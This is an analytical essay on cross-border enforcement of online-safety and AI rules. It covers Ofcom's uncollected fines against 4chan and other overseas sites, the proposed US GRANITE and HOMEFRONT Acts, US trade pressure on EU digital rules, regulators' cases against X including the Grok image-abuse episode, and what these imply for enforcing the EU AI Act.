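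Preston Byrne is an American lawyer who represents the message board 4chan, free of charge, in its dispute with Ofcom over unpaid fines. He argues that a company with no staff, servers or assets abroad publishes at home under its own country's law, and that foreigners choose to visit its site. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), he accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block the site, because a block restricts British internet providers and their customers, but he considers a fine an attempt to govern an American in America.

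This argument is hard to dismiss because every government could claim the same power. If a government may fine any website that its citizens can open, the owner of a small forum has to obey every government. Anyone who thinks Ofcom may fine an American forum has to explain why Russia may not fine a British newspaper. Byrne's list of regimes whose orders he wants to keep out includes Russia as well as Britain and Australia.

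Byrne also objects to the procedure. Ofcom emails its demands directly instead of using the treaties for legal requests across borders, which let the American government review a foreign demand before it reaches an American.

Foreign regulators would struggle to collect fines through American courts, which have long refused to collect other countries' taxes and penalties. The judge who dismissed 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom also remarked that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. That remark was not part of the ruling, so it doesn't bind later courts.

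But a country can have the right to make a rule even if foreign courts won't help it collect the fine. Governments usually apply their consumer and safety laws to anyone who serves people on their territory. A Japanese carmaker has to meet European safety standards for the cars it sells in Europe, wherever it builds them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Squares Off With Brussels Over Its Digital Rulebook* reports that the European Commission relies on the same principle, claiming a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity within the EU.

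This reply works better against a large AI developer than against 4chan. A free forum that simply doesn't block British visitors has done little to seek British business. A developer that charges European subscribers and signs contracts with European companies has sought European business, and the AI Act requires it to appoint a representative in the EU, so it can hardly claim that it never submitted to EU law. The reply is harder to apply to a small developer that publishes a model's weights for free at home and does no business abroad.

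Byrne's compromise, to block but not fine, also suits harmful content better than dangerous models. Blocking a website in Britain stops most British users from seeing it, but if the EU blocks a model, someone elsewhere can still use it to attack a European hospital's computers. Blocking is therefore a weak remedy for some of the gravest risks. A right to regulate based on the developer serving local users also gives the regulator no authority over a model that was never offered locally.

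### Speech, and duties that have little to do with it

The First Amendment protects much speech that European and British laws restrict. Representative Warren Davidson said that foreign governments "have no business policing the speech of American citizens" (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026). NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, warns that a foreign government could silence speech that is legal in America. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) explains that because platforms tend to keep one set of terms worldwide, an EU rule can change what Americans can say to each other.

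Byrne adds that a threat can silence people even if the regulator could never carry it out. According to Davidson's office, Ofcom confirmed in April 2026 that it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses. In *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (2026), Byrne counts only four recipients who publicly refused, all of them his clients, and he takes this as a sign of intimidation. Some of the others may have wanted to keep their British customers, or may have refused in private.

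The speech argument is strong when a duty concerns what a model may say. If a country fined a developer over its chatbot's lawful but offensive opinion on immigration, the developer might find it cheaper to change the chatbot for users everywhere than to maintain two versions. The argument is weak for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal in the United States too. Vergnolle calls it the content whose illegality is "least in doubt", though she notes that the Commission faces intense American pressure to enforce the DSA less.

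Most of the AI Act's duties for the most capable models have little to do with opinions. Protecting a model's weights from theft restricts nobody's speech. Testing whether a model can help someone break into a power station measures an ability, and a report of a serious incident contains facts about a product. California, New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws for AI developers, so these duties are hard to describe as a foreign idea of censorship. A duty to assess whether a model could manipulate voters is more open to that objection, because a regulator might use it to pressure a developer to suppress political content.

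Byrne thinks that "expression" includes developing an AI model, and he lists the AI Act among the foreign laws he sees as intruding on the United States. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, which gives his argument some support. But the First Amendment allows many rules that affect speech incidentally, and a security rule that applies regardless of a model's output would probably be one of them.

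The jurisdiction objection doesn't depend on speech. A company with no European business could raise it against an order to test a model as easily as against an order to remove a post. The risk of trade retaliation doesn't depend on speech either, since retaliation can follow any fine on an American company.

### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally makes foreign governments and their agencies immune from lawsuits in American courts. The act has exceptions, including one for commercial activity, but Byrne argues that they suit an age before the internet. He cites a 2017 case in which Ethiopia infected a Maryland man's computer with spyware. The court found Ethiopia immune because the wrong did not take place entirely within the United States. A regulator that emails its demands from London can claim the same immunity.

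Two bills before Congress would change this. Both have a "shield", which would stop American courts from enforcing certain foreign orders, and a "sword", which would let the target sue the regulator. The table draws on Byrne's account of the GRANITE Act and his analysis in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act* (2026). Byrne supports both bills and published the first draft of the GRANITE idea in October 2025.

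| | GRANITE Act (H.R. 10174) | HOMEFRONT Act (H.R. 10309) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in the House | 27 August 2026, by Michael Rulli | 8 September 2026, by Warren Davidson |
| Shield | Courts may not enforce orders under a "foreign censorship law" that conflicts with the First Amendment | Courts may not enforce such orders unless the conduct would have been unprotected in the US; officials may not assist or extradite |
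| Regulator's immunity | A new exception for these lawsuits | The whole immunity statute set aside for these lawsuits |
| What the target can win | A declaration that the order is unenforceable | A declaration, an injunction, legal fees and $25,000 |
| When the target can sue | Once the regulator serves the demand, even by email | Once the order is "entered" |

Neither bill has become law. The House referred both GRANITE (Byrne, 2026, *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker*) and HOMEFRONT (FastDemocracy, 2026, *HR 10309*) to its Judiciary Committee. GRANITE also has a Senate version, S. 5478 (Tsai, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*). GRANITE was still a proposal on 18 November, when Inserra (2026) argued for it in *The GRANITE Act* on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute. The Free Speech Union of Australia also supports it.

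HOMEFRONT looks tougher, but it may not cover its main targets. Its definition covers orders "issued by a foreign court", but Ofcom and the European Commission impose fines themselves. Byrne wants Congress to add the words "or a foreign state". GRANITE already covers foreign states and their agencies, including Ofcom, but whether it covers the Commission is less certain. *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that the Commission has immunity under a separate law on international organisations. An American judge might have to decide whether an exception in the 1976 Act is enough to remove that immunity.

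A regulator that lost a GRANITE lawsuit would face legal costs and embarrassment but no damages. The loss would also change little in practice, since American courts would probably refuse to collect the regulator's fines anyway. HOMEFRONT could be more expensive. If Congress fixed the definition and all 197 recipients of Ofcom's notices sued and won, the statutory damages would total about $4.9 million, roughly 5% of Ofcom's annual online safety budget of £72 million. The bill might also let winners seize a foreign government's property in the United States, and Byrne expects a major court fight over that.

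R Street prefers GRANITE's restraint on damages, because large awards invite people to sue for the money. It compares the bill to the SPEECH Act of 2010, which passed Congress unanimously and stopped American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fail First Amendment standards. Even so, R Street doubts that private lawsuits are the ideal tool.

Neither bill would protect property in Europe. Writing for a Swedish internet-freedom site, Alexandersson (2026) notes in *GRANITE ACT* that most large social networks have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, and that the EU could still enforce its decisions against them. The same applies to any AI developer with a European office or bank account. Byrne accepts that such companies would have to consider leaving those countries to benefit fully from the shield.

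### American pressure on European enforcement

The US government has mostly applied pressure through trade. On 21 February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Trump administration aggravates tensions with EU over digital regulations*. In April the State Department also targeted AI rules, sending formal protests to the Commission and several European capitals to demand changes to the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Steps Up Pressure On EU Digital Laws* (2025) reported.

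The US and the EU reached a trade deal in July 2025, and their framework agreement included a commitment to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", according to German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. But the dispute continued. In August, Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations, according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*. Washington Examiner's *Looking back on Trump’s crusade against tech regulations abroad* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to looser technology rules in November. After the Commission fined X in December, the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral, among others, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service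 providers*.

By February 2026, prominent Republicans in Congress were considering a law to strip EU officials of immunity, according to Brussels Signal's *US mulls visa bans and stripping immunity from EU officials* (2026). On 21 July, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 lawmakers had asked Trump to open trade investigations. Three days later, Trump announced one under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs over unfair foreign practices. Engadget's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* links the announcement to an €890 million fine on Google.

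ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) welcomed the investigation and called the European measures discriminatory. The Commission replies that its rules apply equally to all companies. Since most of the largest platforms are American, even a neutral rule will lead mostly to fines on American companies, so the number of those fines doesn't show whether the rules discriminate. The discrimination charge is weaker against the AI Act, because the French company Mistral has to follow the same rules for general-purpose models as its American rivals.

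It is hard to tell whether the pressure has worked. Semafor reported in December 2025 that the EU had begun to delay or ease some upcoming rules, but that European officials said the reason was competitiveness. The Commission fined Google after more than a year of threats.

Retaliation can still make a sanction less credible. In the earlier invented example, the threat to hold back a developer's next model was credible because it would cost €100 million and spare the public €300 million of harm. If the United States answered with tariffs that cost European exporters €400 million, the total cost would be €500 million and the developer could ignore the threat. Making the sanction smaller may not help, because the size of the tariff depends on politics in Washington. The fine on X was small for a company of its kind, but Law360 reported that the US government still said in September that it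 would join the court challenge.

### What is left when fines fail

The remaining policy objection is that heavy sanctions hurt the people they are meant to protect. A developer may delay a product or leave a country, and local users then lose a tool that people elsewhere still have. This risk depends heavily on the size of the market. A developer that earns €4 billion a year in the EU is unlikely to leave over a single €600 million fine, but one that earns €20 million in a smaller country might well leave if a separate set of safety tests there cost €30 million.

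This objection is in tension with Byrne's. A regulator that can't collect a fine from a company with no local assets has to rely on measures that work inside its own borders, mainly a block. GRANITE could also remove some of the intermediate sanctions. Byrne reads it as allowing American payment firms and hosting companies to refuse a British disruption order and sue Ofcom, although those with business in Britain would still be subject to British courts. With fewer sanctions to try first, the regulator would have to decide sooner whether to impose a block.

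Byrne says 4chan has accepted the risk of a British block as "a price worth paying". A developer with millions of paying customers in Europe would probably prefer a fine to a block.

Objectors can answer that the difficulty of blocking a popular service is a useful check, because a government has to justify the loss to its own voters. A fine on a foreign company costs those voters very little, so governments will be too ready to impose one. This is a good argument for caution in disputes over what people may read, but it is much less persuasive when a developer sells a model in a country and refuses to let anyone there test whether it is dangerous. Voters can't weigh the loss of the product against a risk that nobody has been allowed to measure.

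## Do fines move a company with no assets in the country?

A regulator may be entitled to fine a foreign company and still never collect the money. Ofcom has often had this problem, because most of its early enforcement under the Online Safety Act was against small overseas services with few or no assets in Britain for a court to seize. If fines can change how these companies behave, they should work as the middle step of an enforcement ladder almost anywhere.

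### The 4chan case

In 2025 Ofcom sent two formal requests for information to 4chan, the American message board that Byrne represents. It asked for 4chan's illegal-content risk assessment and its worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs to calculate the maximum fine. 4chan supplied neither. On 10 June Ofcom announced an investigation into whether 4chan was breaking its wider duties under the Act. On 27 August, before Ofcom had fined 4chan, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington (O'Donovan and Gunawardene, 2025, *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability*).

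Ofcom imposed its first fine on 13 October, charging £20,000 for failing to answer the requests, plus £100 for each further day. The daily penalty would stop when 4chan complied, when the wider investigation reached a final decision, or after 60 days, whichever came first, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a letter of 2 March. 4chan let the 60 days run out, so it owed another £6,000 but nothing more for continuing to withhold the documents. Because the daily rate was so low and the penalty had a fixed end, it is poor evidence about the AI Act's daily payments.

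In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) breaks this down into £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the terms of service. With the earlier penalties, 4chan owes £546,000. When Ofcom asked for the money again in July, 4chan replied that it had no British assets and that Ofcom would have to go to an American court, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

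4chan and Kiwi Farms asked the Washington court to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them. According to the law firm Katten, their grounds included the constitutional rights to free speech and due process, and an American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without ruling on these arguments, because Ofcom is part of a foreign state and so has immunity. The forums had argued that the exception for commercial activity applied, but the judge found that Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses don't ordinarily do.

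The judge remarked in passing on whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment and whether an American court would enforce its fines, but he decided neither question. Since neither company has any presence abroad, he thought Ofcom would probably have to collect in the United States, where the companies could raise their constitutional objections. He added that American courts need not enforce a foreign judgment that is "penal in nature", even one that is compatible with the Constitution. Byrne notes that neither side had argued this point.

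4chan therefore lost the case but got a fairly strong hint that it would not have to pay. Five weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

### Eleven companies and two payments

4chan has been unusually vocal in opposing Ofcom, but most of the other companies Ofcom has fined have not paid either. In his letter of 6 October to the House of Lords committee, Griffiths reported 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

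The figures from Dawes's appearance on 20 October look different. According to the political blog Guido Fawkes, which Tsai quotes, she said that companies had paid two of eleven fines. Four of the offending sites had blocked visitors from British internet addresses, and three were still running unchanged. The two accounts are consistent if "eleven" is the number of companies, since one company can receive several fines, as 4chan did in March.

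| Outcome by October 2026 | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 2 | Unnamed; £135,000 between them |
| Complied without paying | Probably 2 | Youngtek Solutions, a pornography company |
| Withdrew by geo-blocking | 4 | The provider of fapello.com |
| Changed nothing | 3 | Probably 4chan |

The "probably 2" comes from subtracting the other groups from eleven, which assumes that neither of the companies that paid also geo-blocked or carried on unchanged. It is also slightly approximate because Dawes counted sites, and one company may run several.

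The two payments were small. Ofcom has fined several companies £500,000 or more, and if the total received was £135,000, none of them can have paid in full. A few may still pay. The Act gives a company at least 28 days, so a fine from early September might have fallen due only days before Griffiths wrote.

Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) describes collecting a fine as "relatively straightforward" when the company has British assets. A court confirms the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell what the company owns. If the company has no British assets, Ofcom may need foreign police forces and private investigators to find its property, and a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately registered in places where companies have to disclose very little.

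Nearly all of the fines seem to be of this harder kind. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a letter of 18 August, reports £6.1 million in fines up to the end of June against nine companies that are based outside the UK or do not disclose where they are based. Ofcom then fined two more pornography providers, £630,000 in July and £730,000 in September. That makes eleven companies and about £7.5 million, which matches Griffiths's totals. If these are all the fines, Ofcom had not yet fined any company known to be based in Britain, and the low rate of payment does not show how a company with a London office and a British bank account would respond.

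The largest platforms have fought Ofcom in the British courts. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies failed to show that requests about their content moderation were disproportionately burdensome. Meta is also contesting Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to set fines, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. Meta would have little reason to spend money on that challenge if it expected never to pay a fine.

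### Companies that changed before the fine arrived

Whether a company pays its fine is a poor measure of whether enforcement works, since the aim is compliance. The operator of the pornography site Xgroovy had no effective age checks between July and November 2025. It later introduced them and also blocked British addresses, according to MLex's *Porn site operator fined £730,000 by UK regulator over age checks* (2026). Ofcom fined it in September 2026, about ten months after the breach ended. Youngtek was in breach from July to September 2025, and all four of its sites had age checks by the time Ofcom (2026) announced a £600,000 fine in May.

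If these companies changed their sites when the breaches ended, they did so before they were fined, so the fines could not have caused the change, though the expectation of a fine may have. An investigation was under way, and the companies may also have feared a block, trouble with their payment firms, or standing out from competitors that had complied. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the ten most popular adult sites had all adopted age checks by the deadline of 25 July 2025 or soon after.

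The eleven companies are also the hardest cases. Ofcom investigated 69 platforms in its first six months of enforcement and fined one of them, the law firm DLA Piper reported in October 2025. Some of the others were still under investigation, but any company that complied early is missing from the count of fines. Judging the threat of a fine only by the companies that were fined will therefore underestimate it.

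When Youngtek and Xgroovy faced the choice, nobody knew whether foreign companies would pay. Ofcom was still refusing to release its recovery figures in August 2026. Since October, any site owner has been able to look up how few companies have paid and what has happened to those that refused. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a failed attempt to use a severe sanction would expose the threat as empty, and uncollected fines could do the same for milder sanctions.

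The companies were also quicker to fix what the public could see than to hand over information. When Ofcom fined Xgroovy's operator, it was still waiting for information it had formally requested, so it set a further penalty of £200 a day until the company replied or until 3 November, whichever came first. The daily penalty could total about £12,000 at most, compared with £700,000 for the missing age checks. GMX (2026) reports that another company, 8579 LLC, had one site left without age checks when Ofcom fined it in February and had still not given Ofcom a full list of its sites.

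This pattern is a problem for AI regulators. Anyone can check whether a website asks for proof of age, but the AI Office can't judge a model's risk assessment without the developer's documents. The AI Act at least sets the same maximum fine for withholding documents as for the underlying breach.

### Is leaving the country a success?

Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of fapello.com £630,000 even though it had blocked British visitors. Ofcom treats geo-blocking as ending a breach, which makes sense for a duty to protect British children, because children who can't open the site can't see its pornography unless they disguise their location.

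By leaving, the company also excludes itself from the market. British adults lose a site they could lawfully use, just as they would if a court had blocked it. A judge would have had to consider that loss before ordering a block, but nobody has to when the company leaves by choice. The company can also come back, which is why Ofcom wants court orders that would cover a return.

As a rough example with invented figures, suppose a site earns £300,000 a year from British visitors, and age checks would cost it £100,000 a year in fees and lost visitors. It keeps £200,000 if it complies, nothing if it geo-blocks, and £300,000 minus the fines it expects to pay if it ignores the law. With a fine of £600,000, ignoring the law is the most profitable choice in the first year if the site thinks it has less than a one in six chance of having to pay. Ofcom has so far collected less than 2% of the fines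 it is owed, so a company that expects the same odds will keep operating without age checks.

Now suppose the site earns only £5,000 a year in Britain. Age checks are not worth buying, and even a 1% chance of paying £600,000 has an expected cost of £6,000, which is more than the site earns there, so it blocks British users. Fines that are hard to collect may therefore work best on companies with little to lose by leaving, while a company that earns more from local users and has no local assets has reason to stay and ignore them. Real owners also care about their reputation and whether they can safely travel to Britain, so companies won't always follow this pattern.

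A model developer's withdrawal from Europe would satisfy the regulator less, because attackers elsewhere could still use the model against Europeans and the AI Office might lose its leverage over the developer. Geo-blocking would be a reasonable outcome for duties that protect the model's own users, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

### The blocking orders that Ofcom has not used

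If a company neither pays nor complies, Ofcom can ask a court for a business disruption measure, such as a block. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have obtained one. Griffiths described the obstacles to these orders in detail in his letter but did not mention a court granting one.

Ofcom can seek these orders only while a breach continues, so it can't seek one against the sites that have geo-blocked Britain or introduced age checks. The three sites that have changed nothing are presumably still in breach. Ofcom could therefore apply for an order against them under current law, so gaps in the law don't explain why 4chan is still available in Britain.

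Ofcom may think its evidence is not ready, or that too many users would get around a block. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, said at the same Commons hearing that Ofcom would not take foolish risks in important legal cases. He also said that Ofcom had hit the limits of the Act before, mentioned a suicide forum, and suggested Ofcom might ask the government for more powers (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

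Fines have failed against 4chan, but Ofcom has not yet tried the measures that come after them, such as blocking the site, so it is too early to conclude that Britain's strongest sanctions fail. A block might not make 4chan comply either, since 4chan has already accepted that risk. The £546,000 in unpaid fines has not kept British children off the site, but a block would at least keep most of them off.

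### Which AI developers resemble 4chan

A large developer is in a very different position from 4chan, with subscribers, business customers and usually staff in the countries whose rules it might resist. The developer in the earlier example has €4 billion a year in EU revenue, so it takes in the equivalent of the €600 million maximum fine in about 55 days. A regulator with a court judgment could try to seize the developer's local bank accounts and property, and perhaps the money its customers owe it.

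Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, for much the same reason. No large company had tested this in Britain when he wrote, so it remains a prediction, though a sensible one. A large AI developer would probably contest a fine, as the big platforms do, rather than ignore it.

A large developer could try to make fines harder to collect by closing its European offices and selling only through a cloud company, which would take customers' payments and pass them on. But the cloud company probably has European assets, and a regulator could seek an order against it where the law allows. The developer would also give up direct relationships with its customers, which seems a lot to lose to avoid one fine.

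Small developers are closer to 4chan. The AI Act's maximum fine of €15 million for smaller model providers could bankrupt a start-up with European customers, but it would put little pressure on a company of the same size with no assets, customers or plans in Europe. Plans matter because many start-ups hope to expand abroad or be bought by a larger company, and a buyer with European business would not want to inherit the debt. 4chan seems to have no such plans in Britain.

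The closest match among AI developers is a group that publishes a model's weights for free and earns nothing from the people who download them. It has no revenue to lose in any one country, so it can refuse to pay a fine with almost no consequences. Geo-blocking would be less effective than it is for a website, because people outside the EU could download the weights and repost them where Europeans can reach them. A regulator would have more success with the companies that host the files than with the publisher, at least if those companies have offices or customers in the EU, but copies already downloaded would remain.

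## Does step-by-step escalation work on a large company that contests each step?

4chan could ignore its fines because it had nothing in Britain to seize. By contrast, X, the social network that Elon Musk bought as Twitter in 2022, has an Irish subsidiary that runs the service in the EU, where about 95 million people used it each month in early 2025. X can also afford to challenge almost any regulatory decision in court. In December 2025 it belonged to the same corporate group as xAI, which develops the Grok model. These facts make X a better guide than 4chan to how a large AI developer might resist. Regulators in Australia, the EU and Britain have pursued it since 2023.

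### Three years of litigation over a 37-day breach

On 22 February 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent Twitter a transparency notice with 31 questions about what it was doing to stop child sexual exploitation on its service. The deadline was 29 March. Twitter merged into a new company, X Corp, on 15 March. X Corp replied on the deadline but left some questions blank and answered others only in part. The Commissioner wrote on 6 April to list the gaps, and X Corp filled them on 5 May. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) sets out these dates, which both sides later agreed on.

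The breach lasted 37 days and ended 29 days after the letter, but the dispute about it continued for three years. In October 2023 the Commissioner issued an infringement notice for A$610,500, which X could have paid to close the matter. X refused, arguing that the Commissioner had sent her questions to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed, and that the duty to answer them had ended with the merger.

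X lost this argument at trial in October 2024. The Full Federal Court rejected every ground of its appeal in July 2025 and ordered X to pay the Commissioner's costs, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. If X had won, a company might have been able to escape an unwelcome demand by reorganising. AI developers restructure and buy one another fairly often, so the ruling matters to their regulators too, though it binds only Australian courts.

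X then settled. On 21 May 2026 the court ordered it, by consent, to pay a penalty of A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, and A$100,000 towards the Commissioner's costs. The judge accepted that the breach had been short, that this was the first notice of its kind to Twitter, and that answering it had taken a lot of work. He still thought a company of X's size needed a penalty near the maximum, so that the sum would not be "simply a cost of doing business".

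A$650,000 could hardly be anything else for a company like X. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the A$750,000 that X agreed to pay in mid-2026 was worth about A$585,000 in late 2023, slightly less than the infringement notice. X almost certainly spent more on its own lawyers than it saved by delaying. But resisting barely raised the official part of X's bill, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite want stalling to become more expensive the longer it lasts.

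The Commissioner gained a precedent, and eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* presents the result as proof that companies serving Australians must obey Australian rules. But she already had X's answers before any litigation began, so the case provides little evidence on whether courts can extract information from a company that is still withholding it.

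### A case that X won

A week after the settlement, X was in court against the Commissioner again, and this time X was right. Australian law divides online services into categories, each with its own code or standard for the worst kinds of illegal content. Industry bodies wrote the code for social media, and the Commissioner wrote the standard for messaging services. Under her draft standard, a service that fitted both categories would have followed whichever rules suited its main function. She dropped this test from the final version in June 2024. According to an internal email, the change would stop companies from "forum shopping" between the code and the standard.

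Under the new wording, a social network with a chat function had to follow the messaging standard. X objected. On 12 August 2026, in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner*, Justice Raper of the Federal Court of Australia held that a "social media service" cannot also be a messaging service under the Act. The messaging standard, in force since December 2024, had therefore never applied to X, though X still has to follow the social media code.

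A regulator that counted every legal challenge as defiance would have escalated against X even though X had read the law correctly. The EU could easily face a similar dispute, because the AI Act also draws an uncertain line between AI models and AI systems. A developer that denies owing daily payments over its model would have a serious argument, and the AI Office should not treat it the same way as a developer that simply refuses to hand over documents.

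### How the European Commission reached €120 million

The DSA's duties began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. The European Commission sent its first request for information in October and opened formal proceedings on 18 December. It issued preliminary findings seven months later, on 12 July 2024, and fined X €120 million 17 months after that, on 5 December 2025. The decision was the first to find that a platform had broken the DSA.

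The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) finds three breaches by X. The company sold its blue checkmark to anyone who paid, while keeping the design Twitter had used for accounts with confirmed identities. Its public ad archive was hard to search. It also obstructed researchers who had a legal right to study public posts.

*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reviews the evidence. X's reviewers averaged 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a checkmark, and users needed three clicks and a separate help page to find out what the mark meant. Every report from the advertising archive took three minutes and 20 seconds, even an empty one, because the tool checked for an update 100 times at two-second intervals. One study found that the archive held only 58% of the advertisements that a sample of French users had seen. X approved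 none of the researchers' applications before 26 January 2024, and by May it had rejected 95.8% of them.

Fabbri points out that outsiders could have reproduced most of this evidence. Anyone can time a search tool, but they cannot tell whether a developer left a test with alarming results out of its risk assessment. If the Commission needed two years for breaches this visible, a contested case about a model's safety could well take longer.

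X defended itself by arguing that the DSA's wording was vague, that no court had interpreted it and that the Commission had given no useful guidance. It also cited its independent audit as confirmation that the rules allowed different ways of complying. The Commission replied that companies must work out their duties from the day a law applies, or every new law would in practice take effect late. It added that it did not have to accept an audit at face value. Model providers will probably try the same defence, since the AI Act is newer than the DSA and its duties are at least as open to interpretation.

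The Commission divided the fine into €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for the archive and €40 million for the treatment of researchers. It considered the checkmark the most serious breach because the DSA expressly bans deceptive design and because the breach harmed users directly. It counted X's large audience and the length of the breaches, at least 27 months, against the company, and the newness of the law in its favour. The decision lists these factors but contains no formula for calculating the three amounts from them.

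X made it difficult to calculate the maximum fine, which is 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission asked for the turnover of every business Musk controlled, which it regarded as a single economic unit, but X gave only the figure for X Holdings, the social network's parent. The Commission blacked out that figure too, but said the three fines together came to less than 6% of it, so X Holdings had a turnover of more than €2 billion in 2024. A developer inside a larger group would have the same reason to argue about whose turnover counts under the AI Act.

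For supporters of deterrence, the fine's main weakness is that nobody can tell whether X earned more from the breaches than it was fined. The fine works out at about €4.4 million a month over 27 months. The Commission said it had to consider what X might have earned from checkmark subscriptions, extra advertising and the fees it charged researchers, but it did not estimate any of these. It also called the fine a "relatively small proportion" of the group's turnover and a sufficient deterrent, which is possible but needs an argument. If the Commission gives the same discount for novelty under the AI Act, the first developer it fines will pay less than the 3% maximum, which may already be too low to deter.

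### What X did after the fine

The decision also gave X 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the archive and researchers' access (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). If X missed these deadlines, the Commission could impose daily penalty payments. At the maximum rate, these would exceed €270,000 a day based on X Holdings' turnover alone.

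X challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026 but still submitted its proposals for changing the checkmark on time in March, according to heise's *X concedes on initial EU demands*. AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026) notes that X would have risked daily penalty payments if it had offered nothing. Neither X nor the Commission published the proposals at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether they would make the checkmark less misleading.

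Accounts differ on whether X has paid its €120m fine. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported on 19 March that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the payment. Eleven days later Alexandre Alaphilippe, who runs the campaign group EU DisinfoLab, wrote that the Commission would not say whether X had paid or had only given a financial guarantee to cover the fine until the court rules (Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). Either would secure the money for the Commission, which Ofcom has not managed to do with most of the companies it has fined.

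In mid-July the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and researchers' access. X promised faster searches, free data for eligible researchers and terms of service that no longer forbid them to collect public posts automatically. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because its audit measures were weak, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted it anyway, with some clarifications, and gave X six months to carry it out before an outside audit.

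The Commission may have eased off because X had started to cooperate, as Ayres and Braithwaite describe. It may also have acted out of weakness, since it was under heavy American pressure at the time and had overruled its own advisers on the part of the plan meant to check X's work. The audit should help to show which explanation is right.

On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to support X in its lawsuit (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If the General Court cancels the fine, X will have changed its service to satisfy a decision that was partly or wholly unlawful.

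### Grok and the gap between a platform and a model

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok's account on X to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which the account posted publicly. X first blamed the users, warning in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026).

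Ofcom contacted X on 5 January. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Ofcom could investigate only some of the illegal images made with Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act applied to images that Grok posted on X, because other users could see them, but it generally did not apply to images that someone made alone in the separate Grok app. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was "currently unable to investigate" illegal images from the standalone service, and that it was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

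In both cases the same company's model produced the picture, and the harm to the person in it could be equally bad. A regulator whose powers depend on how an image reaches the public can put pressure on the platform but not on the model's developer. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has a broader remit here. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering the development of Grok as well as its use.

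The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (26 January 2026) announced an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok's features to its service, and whether it had sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so. The duty to assess risks before a release is much like the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, which the AI Office could not yet enforce at the time.

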